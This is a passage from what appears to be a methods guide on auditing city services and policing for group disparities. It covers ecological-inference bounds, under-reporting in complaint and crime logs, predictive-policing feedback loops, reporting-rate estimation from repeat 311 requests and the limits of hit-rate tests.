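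Combining extremes in this way can give too wide a range if the extremes can't occur together. With two groups they always can, because anyone reached who isn't in group B is in group A. With three groups, they may conflict. If the service reached 100 people in a mixed area, all 100 could have been Black or all 100 could have been Asian, but not both. Kallus and colleagues therefore calculate which gaps can occur together. They use a linear program, a standard method for finding the highest or lowest value of a sum under constraints.

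Error rates are harder to bound because the denominator is unknown too. The census gives the number of group B households in a district, but not how many live with a fire hazard. Suppose a district has 100 rented homes, 30 of them occupied by group B, and a survey finds hazards in 40 homes. Inspectors visited 20 of the hazardous homes and no others. The gap in overall visit rates, group B's minus group A's, lies between −29 and +67 points. The gap among hazardous homes could be anything from −100 to +100 points, because group B could occupy all 20 that inspectors visited and group A all 20 they missed, or the reverse.

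Other districts may give tighter limits. Kallus and colleagues have an exact formula for the limits when there are two groups. A group's lowest rate comes from assigning as few of its members as possible to the hazards visited and as many as possible to the hazards missed. With more than two groups, one linear program is not enough, so Kallus and colleagues guess how many people in need belong to each group, solve a linear program for that guess, and repeat this over a fine grid of guesses.

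### Mortgage applications and school exams

Kallus and colleagues tested their bounds on 14,903 US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. The applicants were White, Black, or Asian and Pacific Islander, and earned no more than $100,000 a year. The bounds compared each group's approval rate with that of the other two groups combined, using county, income or both as proxies for race. Because the applicants had reported their race, the researchers could check the bounds against the true gaps in approval rates.

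The ranges were fairly wide. Each contained the true gap, but none excluded zero, so the method couldn't show which group had the lower approval rate. County predicted race better than income did, and adding income to county helped very little. No proxy predicted approval well. In a second study, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, genetic proxies predicted race much better and the ranges were narrow.

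Kallus and colleagues also tried a smoothness assumption, which limits how much the racial mix of approved or rejected applicants can differ between people with similar incomes. Even the strictest limit consistent with the data narrowed the range only slightly. Counties are large and often mixed, so an auditor with street addresses could get narrower ranges from block groups, though the mortgage study doesn't show how much narrower.

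Ranges can also be wide when the auditor compares more specific groups, such as poor Black and poor White residents, because published tables often give race and income separately. Even the number of poor Black residents in an area is then unknown. Moon (2025), in *Partial Identification of Individual-Level Parameters Using Aggregate Data in a Nonparametric Model*, worked out bounds for this situation and applied them to standardised exam results from Rhode Island. The ranges for gaps in pass rates were very wide. Moon concludes that researchers with only aggregate data may have to make strong assumptions.

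### Sampling error is a separate problem

A range of −87 to +33 looks like a confidence interval from a very small sample, but the auditor calculated it from complete counts, so more records of the same kind wouldn't narrow it. If the auditor knows the rates only from a sample, sampling error comes on top. For 95% confidence, Kallus and colleagues extend the range from

lower bound − 1.96 × its standard error to upper bound + 1.96 × its standard error.

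Four times as many records would halve both margins, but adding records can narrow the interval only to the range between the bounds, not to a single value. In the mortgage study, the margins were small compared with the ranges.

Sampling error can also make a range look too narrow, because the bounds use a minimum or a maximum in every area, and noise in the area rates tends to lower a minimum and raise a maximum. Kallus and colleagues address this by estimating the rates from one part of the records, applying them to another part and adding correction terms. An auditor should report the bounds and the sampling margins separately. To narrow the bounds, an auditor needs smaller areas, a better proxy or a further assumption.

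### Assuming a direction but not a size

Elzayn and colleagues propose a middle course, monotone ecological inference, which uses the formulas for the errors of the two point estimates. An auditor who knows the sign, but not the size, of the average within-area gap or the average contextual effect can use the corresponding estimate as one end of a range.

If the auditor of the invented town assumes that group B does no better on average than its neighbours, the neighbourhood estimate can't overstate group B's disadvantage, because it is calculated as if neighbours did equally well. The gap must then lie between −87 and −16 points.

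Alternatively, the auditor may have no view about neighbours but assume that people of both groups tend to fare no better in areas where more of group B lives. Ecological regression attributes the whole decline in outcomes across areas to group membership, so under this assumption it can't understate group B's disadvantage. The resulting range is −67 to +33, so either group could be worse off.

An auditor may also be unsure of both signs but believe that they are the same. Elzayn and colleagues call this contextual reinforcement. If both effects favoured group B in the invented town, the gap would have to be both above −16 and below −67 points, which is impossible. Both must therefore work against group B, and the gap lies between −67 and −16 points. The auditor learns the direction of the gap without assuming it. In general, the two point estimates are the ends of the range, but if the regression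 estimate lies outside the Duncan–Davis bounds, the nearest bound replaces it.

These assumptions concern averages, so a few areas where group B does better than its neighbours don't invalidate them. A range for a single area also requires that the two effects have the same sign at that area's composition, and that areas with the same composition have the same group rates. In Area 2, these conditions would put group B's rate between 17% and 50% and group A's between 50% and 83%, while the Duncan–Davis bounds allow anything from 0% to 100%.

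### Vaccination and party

Elzayn and colleagues applied these ideas to their county data on COVID-19 vaccination and party. The table gives the Republican rate minus the rate for other voters, in percentage points.

| Assumption | Range | Reduction in width |
|---|---|---|
| None about neighbours | −77.4 to +52.8 | |
| Neither party's voters do better where more Republicans live | −47.9 to +52.8 | 22% |
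| Republicans do no better than their neighbours | −77.4 to −5.5 | 45% |
| The two effects have the same sign | −47.9 to −5.5 | 67% |

Accounting for sampling error widens the last range only to between −51.8 and −5.1. If the assumption holds, Republicans had the lower rate, but the possible size of the gap still varies by more than 40 points.

Elzayn and colleagues support the assumption with theory and data. If Republicans are more sceptical of vaccines than their neighbours, people of either party who live among many Republicans will meet more scepticism. Counties with many Republicans may also elect leaders less willing to require vaccination. Both mechanisms would make the contextual effect reinforce the gap between neighbours. Republican counties also tend to be poorer and more rural, with less access to vaccination.

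To test this, they linked voter registrations to health records for about 1.3 million registered Republicans and Democrats in 2,576 counties. In counties with a similar party balance, Republicans tended to have the lower vaccination rate. Rates in both parties were lower in counties with a larger Republican share. The linked people may not represent the country, and the records gave party registration instead of votes. The signs stayed the same under different rules for linking the records and after reweighting to match each county's party composition.

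The same authors calculated ranges for individual counties. In Galveston County, Texas, which leans Republican, they estimated a vaccination rate of 36% to 57% for Republican voters and 57% to 89% for Democratic voters. Some of them had earlier used assumptions about signs in a study of US tax audits, with estimated probabilities of race instead of area shares.

### Defending or refuting the sign

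An auditor of a city service would have to make a similar argument based on how the agency works. Contextual reinforcement is plausible if staff give group B's requests less attention and the city provides fewer crews in the districts where group B lives. It is much less plausible if the city sends extra crews to deprived districts but accepts requests only through an English-language website. The extra crews would help everyone in group B's districts, but members of group B who read little English would do worse than their neighbours.

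The assumption of contextual reinforcement fails in two of the four comparisons that Ansolabehere and Rivers checked against true figures. For illiteracy among immigrants in 1930, it would have put the gap between −17 and −1 points, but the true gap was +6. It also fails for the 1968 vote for George Wallace in North Carolina, because the contextual effect among White voters was in the opposite direction to the gap between neighbours.

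The invented town could also be such a case. If group B is 20 points ahead of its neighbours, the true gap of −0.8 points lies far outside the range of −67 to −16.

A survey is the most direct way to check the sign. It needs to record each person's group, area and outcome, but it can be much smaller than a survey designed to measure the disparity. Elzayn and colleagues note that individual records can help establish a sign even when they are too few or too unrepresentative to measure the disparity. The auditor still has to argue that the sign is the same among people who didn't respond.

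Area totals alone are sometimes enough to determine the sign of the contextual effect. If ecological regression gives −110 points and the lower Duncan–Davis bound is −87, regression must have exaggerated group B's disadvantage, so the average contextual effect works against group B. Kuriwaki and McCartan also argue that checking for outlying areas and for too little variation in composition helps diagnose the direction of an ecological fallacy, even when the assumption behind the regression fails.

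Totals can also show that an assumption is false, if no set of individual outcomes fits both the assumption and the totals. Moon tested whether Rhode Island students with the same characteristics had the same average pass rate in every district, and the data ruled this out. Moon also tried assumptions about the direction of differences within groups of students, which were compatible with the data but narrowed the ranges only slightly. Elzayn and colleagues' 67% reduction therefore doesn't indicate what reduction an auditor should expect elsewhere.

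### Contextual effects that follow a straight line

Jiang, King and colleagues (2018), in *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification*, make an assumption about shape instead of direction. They let each group's average rate rise or fall with area composition, but only along a straight line. If *x* is group B's share of an area, the average rates are

group A's rate = *a*₀ + *a*₁*x*, and group B's rate = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*.

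Weighting the two rates by the groups' shares gives a curve for the overall rate:

overall rate = *a*₀ + (*b*₀ − *a*₀ + *a*₁)*x* + (*b*₁ − *a*₁)*x*².

The auditor can fit this curve to the area totals, but the fit gives only three numbers for four unknowns. Earlier researchers resolved this by choosing a value for *a*₁, such as zero. Jiang and colleagues instead find every value of *a*₁ that keeps the line for group A within the average Duncan–Davis bounds at each composition. They calculate a group's overall rate for each value and keep the part of the resulting range that also lies within the group's overall Duncan–Davis bounds.

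Three areas are too few for a real application, but they illustrate the arithmetic. If the lines hold wherever group B's share is between 20% and 80%, as it is in all three areas, the gap lies between −82.5 and +12.5 points. If the lines hold for every share from 0% to 100%, the gap lies between −79 and −3 points. The gap is therefore negative under the second assumption, but that assumption covers areas with shares below 20% or above 80%, which the town doesn't have.

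For the version published under the same title, Jiang, King and colleagues (2019) collected 8,430 datasets with known true rates. Of these, 88% satisfied a rule for using the method. In those datasets, the method's range for a group's rate was on average about 44% narrower than the Duncan–Davis range, and it contained the true rate about 99% of the time. In the other 12%, the method used the Duncan–Davis bounds.

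If the true contextual effects don't follow a straight line, the range may miss the true rate or be empty. Even if the lines are correct, the range can be slightly off when there are few areas, so Jiang and colleagues widen it by a multiple of the standard error. Their *Appendix for “Ecological Regression with Partial Identification”* (Jiang, King and colleagues, 2019) proves that the range can't be empty if the assumptions hold and there are enough areas. An empty range is therefore a warning that one of these conditions has failed, though the lines may not be straight even when the range isn't empty.

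The appendix also adds covariates, such as the population of each area, though one slope remains unknown. Jiang, King and colleagues' R package, *eiPartialID*, implements the basic method. Elzayn and colleagues offer a similar package, *MonotoneEI*, for their own bounds.

### Waiting times

A repair log usually shows how long each person waited as well as whether a crew came. The auditor can bound each group's average wait by assigning group B the longest waits in each area, then the shortest. Suppose an area has ten requests, with waits of 1 to 10 days, and three came from group B. If group B had the three longest waits, its average would be 9 days and group A's would be 4. If it had the three shortest, its average would be 2 days and group A's would be 7. The gap could therefore be as large as 5 days in either direction.

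Equal average waits can hide differences between groups, for instance if one group gets either very fast or very slow service. *Fairness Auditing in Urban Decisions using LP-based Data Combination* (Yang, Miller and Ohannessian, 2023) therefore compares whole distributions using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. The auditor calculates the share of each group served within one day, within two days and so on, and takes the largest gap between the two shares at any cut-off. The distance is zero only if both groups have the same distribution of waits.

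Each cut-off turns the wait into a yes-or-no outcome, so the auditor could calculate the Duncan–Davis bounds for every cut-off separately. This can make the policy look fairer than it could possibly be. Suppose two districts have 200 households each:

| | Group A | Group B | Served on day 1 | Served on day 2 | Served on day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| District 1 | 150 | 50 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| District 2 | 50 | 150 | 0 | 160 | 40 |

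The two groups could have equal rates after day 1 if crews first served all 50 of District 1's group B households and 50 from group A. They could have equal rates after day 2 only if at most 20 of the households served on day 1 belonged to group B, so the rates can't be equal after both days. The fairest possible assignment has 35 group B households among the first 100, which leaves group B 15 points behind after day 1 and 15 points ahead after day 2. The distance is therefore at least 15 points, even though the separate bounds for each cut-off include zero.

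A linear program can find this minimum because it covers all the cut-offs together. It can give each record a weight between 0 and 1 for belonging to group B, require the weights in each area to add up to the census share, and find the weights that make the largest gap as small as possible. Yang and colleagues report that the size of their program grows in proportion to the number of records, so it can handle large logs.

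They applied the method to Chicago's 311 service requests and found small but detectable bounds. Bounds from a log like this may be wrong if the racial mix of the people who make requests differs from that of the residents.

### Choosing what to assume

The invented town shows how the answer depends on the assumption. Each gap is group B's rate minus group A's, in percentage points.

| What the auditor is ready to assume | Gap |
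|---|---|
| Nothing about neighbours or contextual effects | −87 to +33 |
| Straight-line contextual effects where group B's share is 20% to 80% | −82.5 to +12.5 |
| People fare no better where more of group B lives | −67 to +33 |
| Group B does no better than its neighbours | −87 to −16 |
| The within-area gap and the contextual effect have the same sign | −67 to −16 |
| Neighbours fare alike | −16 |
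| There is no contextual effect | −67 |

The best range to report depends on what the auditor knows, and it isn't necessarily the narrowest. An auditor who knows little about how staff choose among residents should use the first row and say that the data don't show which group is behind. If interviews or a small survey show that group B's requests tend to get less attention than their neighbours', the fourth row is easier to defend. Contextual reinforcement also requires evidence about how members of the same group fare in different areas. Straight-line effects suit an auditor who has many areas with varied composition but no firm view about either sign.

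Whichever assumption the auditor chooses, the report should give the Duncan–Davis range beside the narrower one, so readers can see how much of the result comes from the assumption. The auditor should specify the assumption in advance, in the same plan as the choice of comparison.

An auditor who can't justify any row can calculate how large a within-area gap would overturn the conclusion. If group B is *d* points ahead of its neighbours in every area, the town-wide gap is

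−16 + 0.76*d*,

according to the formula for the neighbourhood estimate's error. The gap disappears only when *d* reaches 21 points. Someone who knows the service may be able to judge whether group B could be that far ahead of its neighbours, even without knowing the true figure.

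## When outcome records reflect reporting and enforcement

An agency's log is usually a good record of what the agency did, such as visits and repairs, but a much weaker record of need. Logs of complaints or crimes omit incidents that nobody reported and reports that officials turned away. If these omissions are more common in some areas than in others, an auditor can reach the wrong conclusion even after comparing the groups correctly.

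### From an event to a record

An incident enters the records only if it happens, somebody reports or discovers it, and an official accepts it. For any area,

expected records = incidents × chance of a report × chance that an official records it.

Victims and witnesses make around 80% of crime reports and police at the scene about 6%, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). The same paper describes Kensington, where middle-class residents tended to report crimes and the police tended to accept their reports. The police often rejected reports from the White working class, while racially mixed communities were less willing to report crimes. A low count can therefore have different causes in different places, and a campaign to encourage reporting would do little to raise the count where officers are rejecting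 reports.

Suppose two districts, North and South, each have 1,000 homes, 100 of which have a leaking pipe. Residents report 80 of the leaks in North and 40 in South. The city can afford 60 repairs and divides them in proportion to the reports.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks | 100 | 100 |
| Reported leaks | 80 | 40 |
| Repairs | 40 | 20 |
| Repairs per reported leak | 50% | 50% |
| Repairs per leak | 40% | 20% |

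This policy passes the test of equal rates among those in need when need is measured by reports, but North gets twice the service per leak. If group A makes up 80% of North and 20% of South, and repair rates within each area are the same for both groups, the city repairs 36% of group A's leaks and 24% of group B's. An auditor who measured need by reports would find no gap between the groups.

More years of reports wouldn't reveal the error. Eighty reports could come from 100 leaks that each had an 80% chance of being reported, or from 160 leaks that each had a 50% chance. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) prove in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* that nobody can distinguish these two explanations from a list of reported incidents alone.

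The personal histories that some models use have similar gaps. Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova (2024), in *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that US agencies can routinely see the health-care use of people on public insurance but not of people with private insurance. A risk score built from such data includes a fuller history for people who rely on public services.

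### Patrols that produce their own records

Police discover some crimes themselves, so the records also depend on where officers go. Suppose two areas have the same amount of crime, but past records show 60 offences in the first and 40 in the second. The department has ten patrols a day, and each patrol finds one offence wherever it goes. If the department divides the patrols in proportion to the records, six patrols find six offences in the first area and four find four in the second. The first area's share of the records stays at 60%, and each day's data appear to confirm it. If the department instead sends all ten patrols to the area with more records, that area's share rises to 80% after ten days.

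Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated this kind of feedback for drug crime in Oakland, California, in *To predict and serve?* (2016). To estimate drug use without police data, they combined a 2011 national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but drug arrests in 2010 were about 200 times as common in two clusters of largely non-White, low-income neighbourhoods as in the rest of the city.

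Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the city's drug-crime records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the White rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in all three groups. In a second simulation, they added 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent police and fed the extra crimes back into it. The predicted crime rate in the targeted places rose further and further above the rate elsewhere.

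The 20% was an assumption, so the second simulation shows what would happen if patrols found more crime but isn't evidence that they do. The comparison with drug use also assumes that people commit drug crimes where they live, a weakness that HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016) acknowledges. Lum defends this assumption in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, noting that roughly 65% of the incidents involved possession and that most drug use takes place indoors. Users who buy or carry drugs in another district would still be counted in the wrong place, but that seems unlikely to explain a 200-fold difference.

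### The urn model and its correction

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analysed the feedback loop mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. In their model, one officer covers two areas, and an urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, coloured by area. Each day the officer draws a ball, visits the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour.

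If the two areas have equal crime, the share of balls of each colour settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls, so the department never learns that the areas are alike. If a visit has a 10% chance of finding a crime in the first area and an 11% chance in the second, the officer eventually goes only to the second area. Dividing visits in proportion to crime would send the officer to the second area on 52% of days.

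That result describes the very long run. Starting from 100 balls of each colour, the second area's share would on average reach 60% only after about 14,000 more recorded crimes. The share shifts faster when the difference in crime is larger. Ensign and colleagues also simulated two Oakland areas with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day, starting from the areas' unequal past records and gradually dropping old records. The first area should have received 56.7% of the visits, but its share moved towards 100% over 1,000 days.

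Most departments also receive reports from residents, which arrive whether or not an officer is nearby. Adding these reports to the urn weakens the runaway feedback but doesn't entirely remove it. If reports and discoveries carry equal weight, the formula from Ensign and colleagues gives the busier Oakland area about 60% of visits instead of the correct 56.7%. Even this result assumes that residents of both areas report the same share of crimes. When Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol's algorithm, it remained susceptible to runaway feedback even with many reports.

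The proposed correction discards discovered crimes more often in places that officers visit more often. Suppose an officer goes to one area on 900 days and to another on 100, and every visit has a 10% chance of finding a crime. The records will show about 90 crimes in the first area and 10 in the second. Discarding 90% of the first area's discoveries and 10% of the second's leaves nine in each, which reflects their equal crime rates. Survey statisticians achieve the same result by giving less weight to people who were more likely to be selected.

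The correction changes only the software's input data, so a department could apply it without access to the vendor's code. When Ensign and colleagues tried it on PredPol's algorithm, the predictions fluctuated noisily around the correct shares. An auditor would need a record of where patrols went to make the same adjustment. The correction also covers only incidents that police discover, and Ensign and colleagues warn that it may not work if reporting itself is skewed by area.

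### Models that use only victims' reports

PredPol's makers responded to the Oakland study by saying that their software didn't predict drug crime. MacDonald, the company's chief executive, told Mic in *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that such offences "can be selectively enforced in different neighborhoods". The company also said that it didn't use arrests. A burglary victim calls the police whether or not a patrol car is nearby, so on this view extra patrols don't generate extra records.

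There is some evidence that patrols deter crime. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), a field experiment in Pittsburgh, measured serious offences, whose reporting depends less on police presence. Officers made only four arrests in 20,000 hot-spot patrols, and serious violent crime fell by 24% in the long-term hot spots and 34% in the temporary ones. If patrols do deter crime, a heavily patrolled area may produce fewer records, the opposite of what happens in the urn model.

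Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, accept much of this argument but show that a different bias remains. They used a survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia, from the first half of 2014. Across the city's 19 urban districts, the share of people who had been victims of a crime ranged from 5% to 18%, and the share of victims who had told the police ranged from 13% to 33%.

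They simulated six years of crime to match these rates and trained one model on all the crimes and another only on those that victims reported. Each model chose 50 hot spots a day from a grid of one-kilometre squares. The simulated police discovered no crimes themselves, so patrols did not affect the data. The model trained on all crimes put about the right number of hot spots in each district, but the model trained on reported crimes shifted them towards districts where victims were more likely to report.

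| District | Victims of crime | Victims who reported it | Predicted hot spots as a share of the true number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 18% | 13% | 20% |
| Kennedy | 13% | 28% | 126% |

Usaquén had the highest victimisation rate in Bogotá and the lowest reporting rate. In Rafael Uribe Uribe, another low-reporting district, a square needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy to become a hot spot. A simple moving average of past crimes produced similar errors, so changing the algorithm wouldn't have solved the problem.

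Dividing each district's predicted crime by its reporting rate brought the number of hot spots per district closer to the truth, but the model often chose the wrong squares, because chance had already determined which crimes within a district went unreported. Akpinar and colleagues conclude that fixing this would take separate surveys in hundreds of small areas. An auditor who compares whole districts needs only the district rates to correct the totals.

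Auditors can't safely guess which groups report less. In US research that Akpinar and colleagues review, victims reported 44% of assaults in which both victim and offender were Black, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial pairings. Neighbourhood disadvantage was associated with lower reporting of simple assault but not of robbery or aggravated assault. An auditor who assumed that poor or mostly Black areas always under-report could therefore adjust the data in the wrong direction.

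PredPol's founders also compared their software with human analysts in Los Angeles and, The Markup reports, found about the same overall arrest rate for people of colour under both. That suggests the software was no worse than the analysts, but analysts often work from the same police records, so the comparison doesn't test the records. Simulations can also miss differences in reporting. Semsar and colleagues gave every Baltimore neighbourhood the same chance of a report in their simulation, and they note that different chances would have affected their results.

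Jiang, Liberatore and Preece (2026) tested the effect of missing records in *How crime data incompleteness shapes ethnic disparities in predictive policing*. They trained a forecasting model on Chicago crime records from 2022 to 2024, then retrained it after deleting half or all of the records from communities where one ethnic group was the majority. They counted a predicted crime that didn't appear in the records as potential over-policing and a recorded crime that the model missed as potential under-policing. Then they divided these errors among ethnic groups according to each community's population.

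Deleting a group's records generally lowered its share of the potential over-policing and raised its share of the potential under-policing. The largest shifts followed deletions from Black-majority communities. Battery was an exception, since deleting records from Hispanic-majority and White-majority communities also caused large changes for groups that were not the majority there. Jiang and colleagues deleted records at random within each community and treated the original records as complete, although they know neither is realistic, so their results are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

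Police officers may fail to account for unreported crime even when they are given the reporting rates. *Selection Neglect in Policing Decisions* registers an experiment in which participants choose which of two neighbourhoods to patrol and earn more for picking the one with more crime, including unreported crime. In a task of this kind, police officers' accuracy fell by 36 percentage points when they had to adjust crime reports for reporting rates. Officers who ignored the rates also overrode an algorithm that had already made the adjustment.

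### Estimating reporting from repeat reports

Sometimes the log alone is enough to estimate how readily people report problems. Several residents may report the same fallen tree or pothole, and many cities link these reports so that they don't send two crews. Liu and colleagues use the first report as proof that the incident exists and the later ones to measure how quickly reports come in.

Nobody knows when the incident began, so the auditor starts counting immediately after the first report. The count stops when the agency inspects or repairs the problem, or after a fixed period if that comes sooner. Suppose the log shows four potholes in one district:

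| | Days from first report to inspection | Repeat reports |
|---|---|---|
| Pothole 1 | 20 | 5 |
| Pothole 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Pothole 3 | 25 | 6 |
| Pothole 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 60 | 12 |

The reporting rate is the number of repeat reports divided by the total time:

λ = 12 / 60 = 0.2 reports a day.

If reports arrive independently and at a steady rate λ (a Poisson process), the average time from the start of an incident to its first report is 1/λ, or 5 days. This estimate is rough because it is based on only 12 repeat reports, and the 95% confidence interval for the delay runs from about 3 to 10 days.

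The estimated reporting rate depends on the choice of window. Counting the first reports as well would give 16 reports in 60 days and make residents look quicker to report than they are, because an incident with no reports never appears in the log. Ending the window just before the second report would always give a count of zero. Liu and colleagues prove that the window may end at a time that depends on the reports so far, as it does when an agency inspects a tree sooner because it has received many reports about it. The end can't otherwise depend on the reporting rate.

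The rate also gives the chance that anyone reports an incident before it disappears by itself. If it lasts *T* days, that chance is

1 − *e*^(−λ*T*).

A problem that lasts 10 days has an 86% chance of being reported at least once at a rate of 0.2 reports a day, and a 63% chance at 0.1. Dividing the number of reported incidents by this chance gives an estimate of how many occurred. But the auditor has to know or assume the duration *T*, because logs don't record how long unreported problems lasted.

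The method assumes that the first report of a problem doesn't change how likely people are to make another. This assumption fails if an app shows users that somebody has already reported a pothole, or if a crew leaves a notice on a damaged tree. It also fails for problems inside a building, such as bed bugs, because neighbours may talk to each other and leave the reporting to one person. Liu and colleagues think the method could work for emergency calls about incidents with several independent witnesses. Most burglaries have no such witnesses, so an auditor would still need a victim survey for those.

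A log without repeat reports can still be used to identify areas where crime may be misreported or underreported. Valverde-Rebaza, Pérez-Collado and colleagues (2026), in *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting*, divided Mexico City into 1,058 regions and used 1.8 million crime records to match each region with others that had similar patterns. They then flagged the regions whose mix and timing of recorded crimes differed most from those of their peers. A flagged region may have a reporting problem or just a different kind of street life. Valverde-Rebaza and colleagues say that distinguishing between the two requires independent evidence, such as a victim survey.

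### How quickly New Yorkers report damaged trees

Liu and colleagues applied their method to 223,416 requests about street trees that New York's parks department received between June 2017 and June 2020. The department had marked duplicates only for the 63% of requests that it inspected. The researchers removed repeat reports by the same caller where they could identify them, which left 81,638 incidents. They then estimated how the reporting rate varied with the type of problem, the inspector's risk rating and the location.

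| Problem | Estimated delay in Manhattan | Estimated delay in Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, high risk | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage to a tree | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Root, sewer or pavement problem | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

People in Queens took about twice as long to report the same kind of problem, and some neighbourhoods reported three times as fast as others. A census tract's reporting rate was 5.8% higher with each standard deviation increase in its White share, and about 4% lower with the same increase in its Black share. Reporting was also faster in tracts with higher incomes and more graduates. These differences between places don't show that White New Yorkers report faster than their Black neighbours, because commuters and visitors may also file reports.

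Counting complaints alone would have led to different conclusions. Tracts with more reported incidents per tree tended to have slightly slower reporting, so an official who took a high count as a sign of active residents would often have been wrong.

Tropical Storm Isaias made it possible to test the predicted reporting delays, because most of the damage was known to have happened around noon on 4 August 2020. The department received 15,266 requests that day, compared with about 200 on an average day. When Liu and colleagues sorted the incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay, the groups' average predicted and actual delays had a correlation of 0.88, but the correlation for individual incidents was only 0.20. The estimates are therefore useful for comparing districts or types of problem, but are a poor guide to how long a particular tree went unreported.

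The model also classes 66% of incidents as ones that would never attract a second report. Some may be personal requests, such as asking the city to plant a tree. The estimated delay for every incident in this 66% comes entirely from the behaviour of people who reported other incidents.

Liu and colleagues found broadly similar results in more than 900,000 requests to Chicago's transport and water departments. People reported urgent problems such as open fire hydrants fastest, and reporting was again slower in areas where a larger share of residents were Black. Some other demographic patterns differed from New York's, so an auditor can't apply one city's reporting rates to another.

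### From request to repair

Slow reporting delays inspection and repair, and the agency can add delays of its own. For trees in the highest risk category, Liu and colleagues added the estimated reporting delay to the recorded waits for inspection and repair. The median time from when a problem began to when it was repaired was within 2 days in Manhattan and 14 days in Queens. In the Bronx, people reported problems quickly but the city was slow to fix them, so a publicity campaign to encourage reporting there would do little to shorten the wait.

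In *End-to-end Auditing of Decision Pipelines*, Laufer, Pierson and Garg examined the department's part of the process in more detail. After a request comes in, the department decides whether to inspect the tree, whether to order work, whether to carry it out, and how soon to do each job. At every stage, the researchers compared tracts with different median incomes after adjusting for risk.

Inspectors give each tree a risk score, which the researchers could use when analyzing decisions made after the inspection. For the decision to inspect, they had to predict the score from the type of request, the location and other information available beforehand. The method is the risk-adjusted regression that Jung and colleagues used for police stops, with income in place of race.

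| Decision | Who fared better at the same risk |
|---|---|
| Whether to inspect | Lower-income areas |
| Whether to order work | Higher-income areas |
| Whether to complete the work | Higher-income areas |
| How soon to inspect | Higher-income areas |
| How soon to do the work | Higher-income areas |

An auditor who looked only at the number of inspections would have concluded that the department favours poorer areas. Later in the process, richer areas had the advantage, with areas that had a 10% higher median income getting work about two days sooner after an inspection. Laufer and colleagues suggest that the inspection stage may look different because previous audits had concentrated on it.

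These results are preliminary and use only part of the data. The predicted risk is also less reliable than an inspector's score, because the model was trained only on trees the department chose to inspect. If inspectors skipped risky trees in some areas for reasons missing from the data, the adjustment at the first stage would be wrong. The later stages don't have this problem, so the finding about work orders is stronger than the one about inspections.

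The analysis also starts from requests, so a dangerous tree that nobody reported doesn't count against the department at any stage, even if the department could have found it by inspecting areas where people report slowly. Liu and colleagues recommend such inspections and suggest ordering jobs by when each problem probably began instead of when the first report arrived. The parks department was considering both ideas.

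### Arrests when crime rises

Arrests depend on how much effort officers put into a reported crime. Rotaru and colleagues studied how arrests vary with neighbourhood wealth in Chicago. They trained a model to predict reported violent crime, reported property crime and arrests in tiles about 1,000 feet across, then raised the crime rate in the model and recalculated the expected arrests. According to UChicago's summary, more crime in wealthier areas led to more arrests, while arrests in disadvantaged neighbourhoods dropped. Ishanu Chattopadhyay, the study's senior author, believes responding to crime in wealthy areas draws police away from poorer ones.

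That experiment used a model, so Rotaru and colleagues also looked for the pattern in the raw records. Crime in Chicago rises from February to the summer, and between 2014 and 2017 this seasonal increase was broadly similar, in percentage terms, in rich and poor communities. Over the same months, arrests per crime rose relative to the city average in the wealthier communities and fell in the others.

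Comparing each community with itself at another time of year removes differences in reporting that stay the same all year, but not seasonal ones. For example, summer might bring more shoplifting to rich districts, where shop staff hold the suspect, and more street fights to poor ones, where the participants run away. Arrests per crime could then diverge without any change in police priorities. The researchers had no data on where officers were, so they could only infer that police moved from poor to rich areas. They also compared areas by economic hardship, not race.

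The study mainly gives auditors reason to be cautious about using arrests to measure crime. If extra crime in a poor neighbourhood leads to fewer arrests, a policy that follows arrests will send help away from where it is needed. In Oakland, by contrast, arrests exaggerated drug crime in poor neighbourhoods. Whether arrests overstate or understate need can therefore depend on the offence.

### Why hit rates don't settle the question

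Equal hit rates, meaning equal yields per visit or search, do not prove that an agency applies the same standard everywhere, although agencies often use them to defend an allocation. The spread of risk within an area can distort this test, just as the spread within a group did in earlier examples.

Suppose a city looks for fire hazards in two areas, East and West, with 200 buildings each. In East, half the buildings have a 50% chance of a hazard and half have a 10% chance. In West, half have a 30% chance and half have a 10% chance. Inspectors visit every building in East but only the riskier half in West. They find a hazard on 30% of visits in both areas. The hit rates are equal even though inspectors visit low-risk buildings only in East.

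If the city then visits every building in both areas, the hit rate stays at 30% in East and falls to 20% in West. A critic could claim that inspectors waste residents' time in West, although the earlier rule, which had equal hit rates, was the unfair one.

Hit rates also don't measure what happened before a visit. In the leaking pipes example, crews go only to homes that reported a leak, and they find one every time. The hit rate is 100% in both North and South, but South gets half as many repairs as North for the same number of leaks.

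A district's hit rate also depends partly on how strict its inspectors are, as with Chicago's food inspections. Police patrols that deter burglaries can lower the hit rate, because the prevented crimes leave no record.

A random sample of visits would help with most of these problems. If the city in the first example checked 200 randomly chosen homes in each district, it would expect to find about 20 leaks in each, give or take eight. That is precise enough to show that South's 40 reports don't mean it has half as many leaks as North. These 400 visits would let the auditor compare repairs with leaks rather than with reports.

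## What names add to addresses

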